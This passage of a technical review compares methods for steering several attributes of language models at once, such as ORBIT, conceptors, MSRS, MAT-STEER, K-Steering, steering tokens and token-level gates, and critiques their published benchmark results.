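An optional boost then adds a multiple of Σ g_k·δ_k, where δ_k is the mean difference between positive and negative examples, projected onto the attribute's plane. The plane already contains the mean-difference vector, so the projection leaves it unchanged, and the boost is ordinary addition of raw mean-difference vectors with token-level weights. This addition can change the activation's length.

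Ghasemi and colleagues say that tokens further from the target get stronger correction. This is true of the boost, but it is not true of the realignment when only one attribute is active, because dividing r by its length cancels the weight. Projections of −0.1 and −10 both lead to full realignment, while a projection of +0.1 leads to none. Zero is also an arbitrary boundary, since it need not lie midway between activations with and without the attribute.

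### Opposed attributes in one target

The target is still a weighted sum of attribute directions, so it has the same geometry as plain addition. If two attribute directions have equal weights and a cosine of c between them, the target has a cosine of √((1 + c)/2) with each. For the concise and expert tones, whose cosine is −0.45, this is 0.52, compared with 0.71 for orthogonal attributes. As with vectors of unequal length, a much larger weight on one attribute can turn the target away from the other.

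Steering can also weaken an attribute that needs no correction. Suppose an activation has a projection of +2 on expert and −3 on concise, and nothing else in the joint subspace. The expert weight is zero, so the target is the concise direction alone. Under the published formula, realignment moves the concise projection from −3 to +3.1 and the expert projection from +2 to −1.4. Steering can favour different attributes at different tokens, which may balance the reply as a whole, but the attributes still conflict at each token.

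### ORBIT against plain addition

Ghasemi and colleagues also ran ORBIT on the pairs and triples that they used to test plain addition. These are the average rises in the judge's scores, out of 10:

| Model and attributes | Pairs: addition | Pairs: ORBIT | Triples: addition | Triples: ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, tones | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, traits | 0.74 | 2.27 | 0.41 | 1.83 |
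| Qwen-2.5-7B, tones | 0.93 | 1.37 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, traits | 0.03 | 1.78 | 0.05 | 1.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tones | 0.69 | 1.11 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, traits | 0.58 | 1.67 | 0.35 | 1.97 |

ORBIT led by a wide margin on traits, but on tones it either led slightly or trailed. Its geometric gain was positive in every configuration. Coherence fell by 2 to 7 points out of 100, and accuracy on six short benchmarks mostly stayed within 3 points of the unsteered model's. The traits were still fairly weak, since no model averaged more than about 4 out of 10 on pairs or triples.

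On Llama-3.1-8B, ORBIT scored 5.16 with four tones and 4.90 with five, while addition scored 4.64 and 4.58. Ghasemi and colleagues present this as evidence that the method scales, but they give no unsteered scores for these larger sets. Unsteered replies averaged 5.16 when the judge rated three tones, so ORBIT may have achieved little or nothing with five.

ORBIT can also suppress an attribute by reversing its direction. Steering toward casual and away from expert raised casualness from 1.5 to 8.2 and lowered expertise from 7.3 to 1.4, but coherence fell by 10 points. This pair is easy because a casual reply tends to sound less expert anyway.

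### How much the boost contributes

Ghasemi and colleagues tested whether the joint subspace matters by comparing ORBIT with three simpler methods, which were summing the rotations (which had barely changed the scores), averaging them, and applying them in turn. For empathy and sycophancy on the small Llama model, none of the simpler methods raised sycophancy above 2.00, while ORBIT raised it from 1.94 to 3.44 and empathy from 6.75 to 8.75. The joint subspace seems to help least with concise and expert, the opposed pair that motivated it, where ORBIT averaged 7.03 and the best simpler method averaged 6.91.

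Even the result for empathy and sycophancy may come more from the boost than from the subspace, because the simpler methods use only rotations, whereas the boost adds vectors. In tests on pairs of traits in Qwen-2.5-7B, the unsteered model scored 2.13, ORBIT without the boost scored 2.43, and ORBIT with the standard boost scored 3.51. Realignment therefore contributed 0.30 points and the boost 1.08, nearly four fifths of the improvement. Doubling the boost raised the score to 4.12 but cut coherence from 82 to 57.

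An independent test of Angular Steering also found rotation weak. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards single emotions and recorded the best score, out of 100, at which the text stayed fluent and relevant. The best score was 16.5 without steering, 18.1 with Angular Steering and 58.6 with a mean-difference vector. ORBIT with one attribute and no boost is a form of Angular Steering.

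The experiments lack a control that applies the boost without the realignment. If this control matched the full method, ORBIT's advantage would come from token-level weights and from acting at every layer, and the shared subspace would be unnecessary. The advantage may also depend on the task. Gurgurov and colleagues later combined languages with behaviours across nine models and found that ORBIT scored slightly lower than constant addition (48.2 against 49.6).

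### Conceptors

A conceptor represents an attribute by an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere fitted around the activations of its examples. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, brought the idea to language models from earlier work on recurrent networks. If the N rows of X are the example activations and R = XᵀX/N, the conceptor is

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and α, the aperture, sets how much the conceptor lets through. Along a principal axis of the examples with average squared activation σ, it keeps the fraction σ/(σ + α⁻²). With α = 10, this is 99% for σ = 1, 50% for σ = 0.01 and 1% for σ = 0.0001. A conceptor is therefore a soft projection, which fades out directions that the examples rarely use where a hard projection would delete them.

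Conceptor steering replaces the activation h with β·C·h, where C is the conceptor and β sets the strength. This differs from adding a vector because a conceptor can shrink a component of the activation but cannot reverse it or create one that is absent.

Two conceptors combine through a version of Boolean logic. NOT is I − C, and AND is

C₁ AND C₂ = (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

The AND of two conceptors keeps roughly what the two attributes share. If both conceptors keep 90% of a direction, AND keeps 82% of it, but if one keeps 90% and the other 10%, AND keeps 9.9%.

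Postmus and Abreu tested conceptors on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, using simple functions such as giving a word's antonym or its translation. On single functions, conceptors did better than adding a steering vector. On GPT-J, combining two conceptors with AND did better than averaging two steering vectors on three combined tasks. These are old models and narrow tasks, so the results are weak evidence about combining tone or personality in current assistants.

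In the main follow-up, *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) built each conceptor from both ends of a concept, such as positive and negative sentiment. A conceptor treats h and −h alike, so one built this way strengthens sentiment in general without steering toward either end. On political questions, this method raised the probability of a left-leaning answer from 0.64 to 0.80 in a model that already leaned left. An operator who wants warmth without sycophancy needs to steer toward a particular end of each concept.

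The test of combinations on Gemma-2-2B used 300 multiple-choice questions for each of two pairs of concepts. Each question had one answer that matched both concepts, one that matched only the first, one that matched only the second, and one that was neutral. Overlap here is 1 if the two concepts' main subspaces coincide and 0 if they are orthogonal.

| | Politics and sentiment | Abortion and LGBTQ rights |
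|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the answer matching both, unsteered | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| The same, with AND | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Probability of the target-only answer, unsteered | 0.27 (sentiment) | 0.20 (abortion) |
| The same, with the target AND NOT the other concept | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The shifts are modest, even with the best settings for each method. For politics and sentiment, AND raised the probability of the joint answer without making the model choose it more often. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues conclude that AND needs concepts with shared structure. Addition needs concepts with little shared structure, such as German and brevity, whose vectors are nearly orthogonal. The AND of their conceptors could be almost empty.

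The combination test did not include vector addition as a baseline. In tests with single concepts, conceptors produced degenerate text in 13% of settings when blended with the original activation and 38% when they replaced it. Two additive methods did so in 58% and 30% of settings. One added the average activation over both ends of the concept, and the other added that average minus an average over random sentences. Neither used the usual mean-difference vector, so the comparison doesn't show that conceptors are less likely than ordinary steering vectors to produce degenerate text.

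### Subspaces as filters

A subspace can also be used to filter a steering vector before it is added in the usual way. Xenos and colleagues look for directions along which activations vary a lot for the target concept and little for other concepts, then keep only the part of the steering vector that lies in the subspace those directions span. In one test, they drew about 90% of the examples from a single topic. The unfiltered vector then had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic's direction and lost 46% of its steering score, while the filtered vector had a cosine of 0.07 and lost 12%.

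*Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) finds the main directions in which activations vary over 500 prompts, projects every trait vector onto them, and adds each vector at its own layer. The projection is a more general filter that keeps whatever varies most, whether or not it belongs to the trait. Xenos and colleagues' filter targets contamination more directly, but they tested it on only one concept at a time. Cleaner vectors should have fewer side effects when combined, which is worth testing.

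### Shared and private subspaces

*Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes MSRS, a method that gives the attributes one shared subspace and one private subspace each. To find the shared subspace, MSRS averages the activations for each attribute, applies singular value decomposition to the averages, and keeps the fewest directions whose singular values make up 60% of the total. It then finds the private subspaces one at a time, as in Gram–Schmidt. For each attribute, it removes everything in the shared subspace and in earlier private ones, and takes the main directions of what remains, so later attributes get only directions that earlier ones have not taken.

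Because the formula uses average activations instead of differences between positive and negative examples, the shared subspace may partly represent what all text has in common. The subspaces are only a starting point, however. Training then adjusts the intervention

h' = h + Rᵀ·diag(m(h))·(W·h + b − R·h)

Here the rows of R are the steering directions, W·h + b gives the desired level along each, and R·h is the current level. The small network m(h) uses the activation to give each direction a weight between 0 and 1. Training rewards correct answers, and it also pushes R to stay near the original subspaces and m(h) to give more weight to the shared subspace and the relevant private one.

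The best evidence for separate subspaces comes from steering Llama-3-8B to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The unsteered model won 12% of comparisons on instruction following and scored 49.1% on refusal. Training both attributes in one space raised the win rate to 30% but lowered the refusal score to 45.1%. MSRS raised both, to 36% and 52.9%, but it also added the weighting network, so the separate subspaces may not explain all of the improvement.

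The benefit shrinks as attributes accumulate. Jiang and colleagues trained MSRS on up to ten at once, and these are four of the scores on Llama-3-8B:

| Attributes | Total dimensions | Truthfulness | Accuracy on bias questions | Instruction-following wins | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.6% | 60.8% | 12% | 49.1% |
| 1 | 4 | 43.5% | 64.8% | 35% | 53.1% |
| 3 | 12 | 39.6% | 64.7% | 37% | 53.2% |
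| 5 | 17 | 38.7% | 62.5% | 26% | 51.8% |
| 8 | 21 | 37.9% | 62.0% | 12% | 50.9% |
| 10 | 24 | 36.9% | 59.2% | 8% | 50.3% |

Jiang and colleagues blame the decline on dominant attributes taking over the shared subspace, but conflicting training goals could also produce it. A shortage of space is an unlikely cause, since 24 dimensions are a tiny part of the model's 4,096. Jiang and colleagues also recommend eight dimensions in total, but their reported scores for four dimensions match the unsteered model's on all ten measures, which looks like a copying error.

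ORBIT and MSRS have been compared directly on HelpSteer, a set of prompts with replies that people rated for qualities such as helpfulness. Both groups used Llama-3-8B and a GPT-4o judge scoring from 0 to 4, and aimed to increase helpfulness and coherence and reduce verbosity. Ghasemi and colleagues ran ORBIT without its boost.

| | Jiang and colleagues: unsteered | Jiang and colleagues: MSRS | Ghasemi and colleagues: unsteered | Ghasemi and colleagues: MSRS | Ghasemi and colleagues: ORBIT |
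|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.76 | 3.89 | 3.47 | 3.26 | 3.47 |
| Coherence | 3.41 | 3.96 | 3.68 | 3.48 | 3.76 |
| Verbosity | 2.33 | 2.04 | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.50 |

MSRS improved all three qualities in its developers' tests but none in their competitors' tests. Differences in prompts or training could explain the discrepancy, and neither result establishes which method is better.

### Adding one more attribute

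The methods differ more clearly in the work they require when an operator wants another attribute:

| Method | New examples | What changes | Training | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORBIT | Up to 150 contrast pairs | A new plane and joint basis | None | Boost size for each combination |
| Conceptors | About 100 contrast pairs | A new matrix and combination | None | Aperture and strength |
| MSRS | Up to 1,000 labelled examples | The shared subspace and the private ones | All attributes together | Few settings, if the defaults hold |

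Retraining MSRS does not take long. For three attributes, Jiang and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to extract the subspaces and half an hour to train on one older graphics processor. Conceptors need no training, but they take more storage, because a conceptor for a stream with 4,096 entries has 16.8 million numbers, while a steering vector has 4,096.

Adding an attribute without training can still change how well the existing ones work. In ORBIT, a new plane enlarges the joint subspace, so realignment replaces more of each activation, even at tokens where the new attribute has a weight of zero. An operator who adds brevity to a working combination of German and warmth therefore has to measure German and warmth again.

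## Learning to steer several attributes jointly

Researchers who extract each vector separately discover a conflict only after combining the vectors. Joint training combines them from the start, so a conflict raises the loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce by adjusting the intervention. The clearest evidence that joint training helps comes from Gurgurov and colleagues, who kept their vectors fixed and trained only the gates that set the coefficients. Training the gates together instead of separately raised the average score for a language and a behaviour from 64.8 to 82.5.

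How much training can correct a conflict between steering vectors depends on what the loss measures. A loss based on activations at one layer can measure overlap between the vectors, but not how later layers respond to their sum. A loss based on the model's output, for text that should show both attributes, reflects both the overlap and the later layers' response.

### Training vectors and gates together

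Like MSRS, MAT-STEER learns one intervention for a fixed set of attributes. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind TopoSteer, introduced it in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*. Each attribute t has a vector θ_t and a gate G_t, and the activation a at each token of the prompt becomes

a' = a + G₁(a)·θ₁ + … + G_T(a)·θ_T, with G_t(a) = σ(w_t·a + b_t)

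The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the gate for bias should be nearly open at "harmed" and nearly closed at "the". MAT-STEER then rescales a' to the length of a. The method acts on the output of one middle layer's attention step, which the model adds to the residual stream.

Training uses good and bad replies for each attribute and learns all the vectors and gates at once. The loss has four terms:

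1. **Matching.** For each attribute, this term measures how far the steered activations of bad replies are from the activations of good ones. It compares whole distributions, including their spread, so the replies don't need to come in pairs.
2. **Preservation.** The squared gate values on good replies, ΣG_t(a)², discourage steering where an attribute needs no correction.
3. **Sparsity.** The gate values on bad replies, Σ|G_t(a)|, discourage steering at more tokens than necessary.
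4. **Orthogonality.** The squared cosine between every pair of vectors discourages overlap.

The matching term is computed with all the vectors active, so it can reflect conflicts between them. If the truthfulness vector counteracts the toxicity vector, the steered activations of toxic replies stay far from those of good replies. But the term covers only one layer, and each example illustrates only one attribute, so training never tests whether a single reply can show all the attributes.

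Training can also shrink both gate penalties without changing what the intervention does. When a gate is nearly closed, lowering b_t by 0.69 halves the gate's value, and doubling θ_t restores the original shift. How far training shrinks the penalties this way may depend on details such as the learning rate, which could make the method hard to tune.

### Gains and ablations

Nguyen and colleagues trained MAT-STEER on truthfulness, toxicity and bias together. On Llama-3.1-8B, it beat the best of nine other methods by 3.3 points on TruthfulQA, 1.7 on Toxigen and 2.2 on BBQ. The other methods included prompting with examples, fine-tuning and merging separately trained adapters. On Qwen2.5-7B, MAT-STEER led by about 2 points. It also needed little data. With a tenth of the TruthfulQA training set, it scored 60.1%, while two kinds of fine-tuning scored 54.1% and 56.0% with the full set.

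These results show that one intervention can improve three attributes, but each benchmark tests only one of them. The comparison also lacks a version of MAT-STEER trained on a single attribute, which would show how much performance on each attribute drops when the others are added.

HelpSteer comes closer to testing a combination, because GPT-4 scored each steered reply on all five of the dataset's qualities. MAT-STEER's replies had the higher average score in 56% to 74% of comparisons, depending on the competitor. Some of these wins may reflect longer replies, because verbosity is one of the five qualities and a higher verbosity score counted as better. Both groups that later compared ORBIT and MSRS on HelpSteer tried to reduce verbosity instead.

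An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, gave these TruthfulQA scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49.9% |
| Matching only | 53.8% |
| Matching and orthogonality | 54.4% |
| Matching and preservation | 55.5% |
| Matching and sparsity | 56.7% |
| All four terms, without rescaling | 59.9% |
| Full method | 61.9% |

The orthogonality term, which targets conflicts between vectors most directly, helped the least. Limiting where the vectors act helped more. But this test measured only truthfulness, so it could have missed a benefit of orthogonality for the other two attributes.

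Nguyen and colleagues also report that using gates to choose which tokens to steer works better than steering every token, but that comparison is unreliable. The unsteered scores, labelled as Llama's, are identical to those reported elsewhere for Qwen. Two of the three scores for steering every token also match another method's Qwen scores, so the table may compare different models.

### Attempts to reproduce MAT-STEER

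Three other groups have had difficulty with the method. Gurgurov and colleagues found its training goals hard to balance, and the second attribute often had little visible effect. They add that this doesn't prove the method ineffective in general. Ghasemi and colleagues got it to run on personality traits with Llama-3.1-8B, but it raised the judge's average score only from 1.42 to 1.51 out of 10 for single traits and from 1.71 to 1.78 for pairs.

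Ogasawara and colleagues could not fully reproduce the data split and could not adapt the code. Their unsteered score of 89.0% on Toxigen is nearly twice the original score. Their use of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B probably doesn't explain the gap, because Nguyen and colleagues also tested a chat version, which scored only 50.0%. Both groups used the same scoring code, so the difference more likely comes from the data or the prompts.

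All three groups were developing competing methods and had less reason to tune MAT-STEER carefully. But none of them reproduced its published gains, so those results are weak evidence that learned vectors combine better than extracted ones.

### Following a classifier's gradient

K-Steering, the method of Oozeer and colleagues, stores no steering vectors. It trains a small neural network to recognise styles from an activation x, then moves the activation in the direction that most increases the scores of the wanted styles. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units:

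f(x) = W₃·ReLU(W₂·ReLU(W₁·x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and f_k(x) is the score for style k. The loss is the average score of the styles to avoid minus the average score of the target styles, and the update is

x' = x − α·∇L(x)

where ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α sets the strength.

If the classifier were linear, with f_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k, its gradient would be w_k for every activation. K-Steering would then add the same vector everywhere. With hidden layers, the gradient is

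∇f_k(x) = W₁ᵀ·D₁(x)·W₂ᵀ·D₂(x)·w_k

Here w_k is row k of W₃ written as a column, and D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each hidden unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Different activations switch on different units, so the direction varies. For example, the gradient of ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) is (1, 0) at the point (2, −1), (0, 1) at (−1, 2) and (1, 1) at (2, 2).

Oozeer and colleagues say that this avoids the assumption that behaviours combine linearly, but it does so only partly. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at any one activation, a single step towards two styles is still the average of the steps towards each, and opposing steps cancel. Several smaller steps, with the gradient recomputed each time, can follow a curved path, but the main experiments used one step.

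The classifier also learns little about combinations of styles, because each training reply shows only one style and the training objective makes the styles compete for probability. K-Steering trains on all the styles together, but its training data has no replies that are both casual and concise.

### Results for one, two and three styles

The table shows how much steering raised the average probability of the target styles, according to the separate classifier that reads the model's last layer. Averaged mean-difference vectors are the comparison:

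| Styles | Method | OLMo-2-7B, tones | Llama-3.2-3B, tones | Mistral-7B, tones | OLMo-2-7B, debate | Llama-3.2-3B, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vector | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| 1 | K-Steering | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | Averaged vectors | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 2 | K-Steering | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Averaged vectors | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
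| 3 | K-Steering | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

K-Steering did best in 14 of the 15 comparisons, all except pairs of tones on Mistral. Its gain shrinks from one target style to three partly because the largest possible gain also shrinks. If the classifier's probabilities add up to 1, as its design implies, two target styles can average at most 0.5 and three at most 0.33. With ten debating styles, the unsteered average is 0.1, so the largest possible gains are 0.9 for one style, 0.4 for two and 0.23 for three. K-Steering achieved about 62%, 63% and 39% of these, respectively.

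The measure may favour K-Steering, because the classifier that scored the results had the same design as the one used for steering. Luke Marks, one of the developers, reported even better results in an earlier blog post, where the scoring classifier read the same layer that K-Steering had changed. Even in those results, one of three target tones was sometimes almost absent.

Oozeer and colleagues also had GPT-4o-Mini judge 15 cases in which the classifier favoured K-Steering. It agreed with the classifier in 10 of them, which is weak support, since a judge choosing at random would agree at least that often about 15% of the time. Its average scores out of 10 for K-Steering and averaged vectors were 3.5 and 2.7 with one style, 2.7 and 2.4 with two, and 2.8 and 2.7 with three. When the researchers steered at every layer, the two methods each won two of six comparisons and tied in the other two.

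Independent tests of K-Steering are even less favourable. In tests by Gurgurov and colleagues across nine models, K-Steering averaged 43.2 on pairs of a language and a behaviour, compared with 49.6 for constant vectors. When Ghasemi and colleagues steered pairs of tones or traits, K-Steering changed the average score by between −0.15 and +0.13 points out of 10, while plain addition raised it by 0.03 to 0.93.

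Weak steering may explain part of this failure. On Qwen-2.5-7B, K-Steering left both the scores and the coherence almost unchanged. Ghasemi and colleagues tried strengths only up to 32, while Marks found that about 50 was usable on Llama-3.2-3B and 500 on Qwen2-1.5B. These values depend on how many examples the model processes at once, so they don't transfer directly. On the Llama models, however, coherence fell by several points with little gain in the target attributes, so stronger steering probably would not have helped there.

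### Learning composition at the input

A third approach adds trained tokens to the prompt instead of modifying activations. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method. Each behaviour has a steering token, a learned vector that enters the model as if it were a word. A separate composition token between two steering tokens signals that both apply. Because each token has its own position in the prompt, their vectors are not summed directly, and the model can attend to each one separately.

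Training has two stages, and the model's weights stay fixed in both:

1. For each behaviour, the model answers a question with a written instruction, such as "Answer in Spanish". Training adjusts the steering token until the model predicts nearly the same words when the token replaces the instruction.
2. With the steering tokens fixed, training adjusts the composition token in the same way, this time using pairs of instructions. An extra penalty keeps it roughly orthogonal to the steering tokens.

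The second stage measures how two behaviours interact in the model's output, which neither MAT-STEER nor K-Steering does.

The 15 behaviours were languages, length ranges, letter case and numbers of sentences, so a program could check every reply. To test generalisation, Radevski and colleagues left four of them out of the second stage: German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences. These four still had their own steering tokens from the first stage. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B satisfied every requirement. "New" combinations include at least one of the four:

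| Method | Two behaviours, familiar | Two, new | Three, familiar | Three, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Merged adapters | 81.5% | 44.8% | 58.4% | 17.6% |
| Steering tokens side by side | 81.3% | 62.1% | 59.6% | 33.2% |
| With the composition token | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% |
| Composition token and instructions | 92.2% | 76.3% | 87.9% | 62.9% |

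The composition token was trained only on pairs, yet it raised success on new triples from 33.2% to 59.5%, so it clearly learned something general. Its scores were lower on new combinations, but written instructions lost even more, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the token generalised poorly. Some of these combinations are harder. For example, German capitalises all nouns, which conflicts with some of the letter-case requirements.

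Adding training examples with three behaviours didn't help much. On Qwen3-8B, success on new triples stayed at about 60%, and on Qwen3-14B it fell from 68.0% to 63.9%.

The tokens' advantage over written instructions is mostly limited to Qwen models. On Llama, OLMo and Gemma models, the tokens did about as well as instructions or slightly worse on new triples. A larger Qwen model wrote the training answers, which may have favoured Qwen models. Using tokens and instructions together was more reliable, raising success on new triples from 40.2% to 52.9% on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Part of that gain could come from stating each requirement twice.

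The order of steering tokens also matters. Rearranging three of them changed Qwen3-8B's success rate by more than 20 points on average, compared with 15 to 18 points for written instructions. Order doesn't matter for vectors added at the same layer.

Radevski and colleagues also tested mean-difference vectors, which satisfied both requirements in under 2% of replies. Even the successful replies scored only 1.1 out of 5 for quality, so the steering had badly damaged the text. These results are weak evidence about well-tuned vectors, which have combined language with other behaviours far more successfully in other studies.

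### New attributes and new combinations

The three methods differ in how much work they need when the operator's requirements change:

| | MAT-STEER | K-Steering | Steering tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | About 200 good and 200 bad replies per quality on HelpSteer | Replies that each show one style | 50,000 prompts per behaviour, plus replies that show pairs |
| Loss based on | Activations at one layer | Classifier's predictions of single styles | Model's output for one or two behaviours |
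| New attribute | Retrain all vectors and gates | Retrain the classifier | Train one token |
| New combination of known attributes | Retrain, or switch off vectors that the others were trained with | Change the target styles and recalibrate | Rearrange the tokens |

Ghasemi and colleagues object that learned methods need retraining. MAT-STEER needs it whenever the set of attributes changes, but K-Steering needs it only when an attribute is new. Ghasemi and colleagues also say that steering tokens need training for each combination, but the results on new pairs and triples contradict this.

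Steering tokens have the best evidence of generalising to new combinations, but they need by far the most data. Radevski and colleagues tested them only on requirements that a program can check, so an operator who wants short, warm replies in German could draw on these results for language and length, but not for warmth.

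## Adjusting each vector's strength token by token

A constant coefficient applies the same push at every token, including tokens where the model would show the attribute without it. For example, once a reply has begun in German, the model tends to continue in German anyway. Continuing to add the German vector makes the total shift larger and can disturb the other attributes. For small pushes, the interaction between two vectors is proportional to the product of their coefficients, so it is zero at any token where either coefficient is zero.

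A constant coefficient can waste strength on tokens where steering can't change the attribute. Suppose that damage to the text grows with the square of the coefficient, benefit grows in proportion to it, and only one token in four responds to steering. A coefficient of 1 at all four tokens then produces 4 units of damage and 1 unit of benefit. A coefficient of 2 at the responsive token alone produces the same damage but 2 units of benefit.

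Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, prove the general rule for diffusion language models, which refine all the words of a text together over many steps. If every step is equally sensitive to damage, then for the same total damage

(best effect / constant effect)² = 1 + CV²

where CV is the standard deviation of the steps' responsiveness divided by its mean. In MDLM, a small diffusion model, 71% of the growth in topic features came in the first eighth of the process. If responsiveness followed this growth and the rest were spread evenly, the best schedule would be about twice as effective as a constant one. Sentiment formed later in the same model. It was half formed 23% of the way through, compared with 2% for topic, so the two attributes may need steering at different times.

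### Strength set by the change in prediction

Ordinary language models write one token at a time, so any adjustment to the steering strength has to happen as the text is generated. In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) first tested simple schedules on Mistral 7B. When they steered towards Italian at the first token only, a reply about two types of desert biome began with "Due", Italian for "two", but then continued in English as "Due to the arid climate". Constant steering kept the reply in Italian but produced nonsense at high strength. Reducing the strength steadily to zero worked better, but the best starting value still varied by attribute.

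Their method, Dynamic Activation Composition, sets the strength of each vector at each token:

1. Compute the probabilities p of the next token without steering.
2. Compute the probabilities q with the vector added at a coefficient of 2.
3. Keep only the tokens that are most likely under p or q, and rescale both sets of probabilities to add up to 1.
4. Set the coefficient to a = min(Σ p·ln(p/q), 2).

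The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when steering would leave the prediction unchanged. If the unsteered model gives an English word a probability of 0.9 and an Italian one 0.1, and steering reverses these probabilities, the coefficient is 0.9×ln 9 − 0.1×ln 9 = 1.76. A few words later, the steered and unsteered models might predict the same Italian word with equal probability, and the coefficient would fall to zero.

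Scalena and colleagues combined each of four languages with either informality or a safety-related attribute. In most cases, their method gave the best balance between showing both attributes and keeping the text fluent. The strength it set generally fell sharply after the first few tokens, so even the declining schedule probably steered too strongly in the middle of replies.

The divergence measures how much a vector would change the prediction, not whether the change would be an improvement, so a vector that damages the text could receive a high coefficient. The method also computes each vector's divergence without the others, so it can't detect a conflict between them. It is also slow. Gurgurov and colleagues count two forward passes per token instead of one, and the formula seems to require another strongly steered pass for each additional attribute.

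### A linear gate at every layer

A trained gate avoids the extra passes by reading the coefficient directly from the current activation. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep a unit steering vector d fixed at each layer and compute

a(h) = w·h + b

h' = h + a(h)·d

Training adjusts only w and b, to make the words of example replies more likely. Stolfo and colleagues' coefficient for format instructions, z̄ − h·u, is the special case where w = −u and b = z̄. The trained version can respond to anything in the activation, not just how much of the attribute is already there. Its coefficient can also be negative, and the gate then subtracts its vector.

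Because the coefficient can change sign within a reply, a single sentiment vector per layer can push different passages in opposite directions, which a constant coefficient could not do. Hsu and colleagues used this to make one field of a structured reply more positive and another more negative, while a third field still reproduced its source text.

Gurgurov and colleagues apply these gates to combinations of vectors. They extract each direction from 900 examples with the attribute and 900 without it, then train the gates on 60 example replies. For single attributes, they also limit how much the gates vary the strength, by penalising them for moving away from the best constant coefficient. Removing this penalty lowered the average score by 3 to 5 points on two Llama models.

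They combine the gates in three ways:

- **Separate:** train each gate with only its own vector active, then use the gates together.
- **Sequential:** keep the first attribute's gates fixed and train the second attribute's gates with both vectors active.
- **Joint:** start from the separately trained gates and train all of them together, with every vector active.

Separate gates can set the wrong strengths because each one reads activations that the other vector has changed. Suppose the German vector has moved the stream by 2 units along direction d, and the brevity gate has w·d = −0.5. The brevity coefficient then drops by 1, even if the reply is no shorter than before. Gurgurov and colleagues steer at every layer, so these errors can accumulate from layer to layer. Training the gates one after the other lets the second correct for the first, while training them together lets both adapt.

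### Nine models and 126 pairs

Gurgurov and colleagues tested nine languages with 14 behaviours, which were the two opposite ends of seven attributes. These are the harmonic means, averaged over all 126 pairs:

| Model | Prompting | Constant | Separate gates | Sequential gates | Joint gates | ORBIT | K-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2 | 45.4 | 73.3 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 48.7 | 51.3 |
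| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.9 | 47.3 | 61.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 | 41.8 | 53.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 78.5 | 58.4 | 73.9 | 82.8 | 86.4 | 27.1 | 32.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.4 | 49.5 | 68.7 | 80.6 | 85.1 | 42.9 | 30.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 73.9 | 63.5 | 66.4 | 83.0 | 86.6 | 53.2 | 25.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 68.9 | 56.1 | 63.5 | 76.6 | 82.3 | 50.4 | 35.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.6 | 64.7 | 50.8 | 76.4 | 82.5 | 55.8 | 59.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.7 | 24.3 | 60.6 | 74.3 | 81.5 | 47.0 | 32.0 |
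| Aya-Expanse-8B | 72.5 | 38.2 | 65.2 | 75.8 | 77.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Average | 72.4 | 49.6 | 64.8 | 78.3 | 82.5 | 48.2 | 43.2 |

Joint gates scored highest on every model. Separate gates usually beat constant coefficients but did much worse than them on Gemma-2-9B. Sequential training adapted only one of the two attributes' gates, but it produced about three quarters of the improvement that joint gates showed over separate gates.

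Ghasemi and colleagues treat choosing a strength for each input and combining attributes as distinct, compatible problems. The results for separate gates suggest that the problems are hard to separate, because the right strength for one vector depends on which others are active. Used alone, these gates averaged 84.1, ahead of prompting at 80.3 and constant strengths at 74.8, but in pairs they fell behind prompting.

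The constant baseline could have been stronger, because Gurgurov and colleagues didn't choose a layer for each attribute, as Kang and colleagues did, or retune the coefficients for each pair. Its scores also varied widely across languages, averaging 70.6 for English but 26.5 for Arabic, while joint gates stayed between 79.7 and 85.3. Tuning a constant vector for each pair might have narrowed the gap.

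### Where prompting is still better

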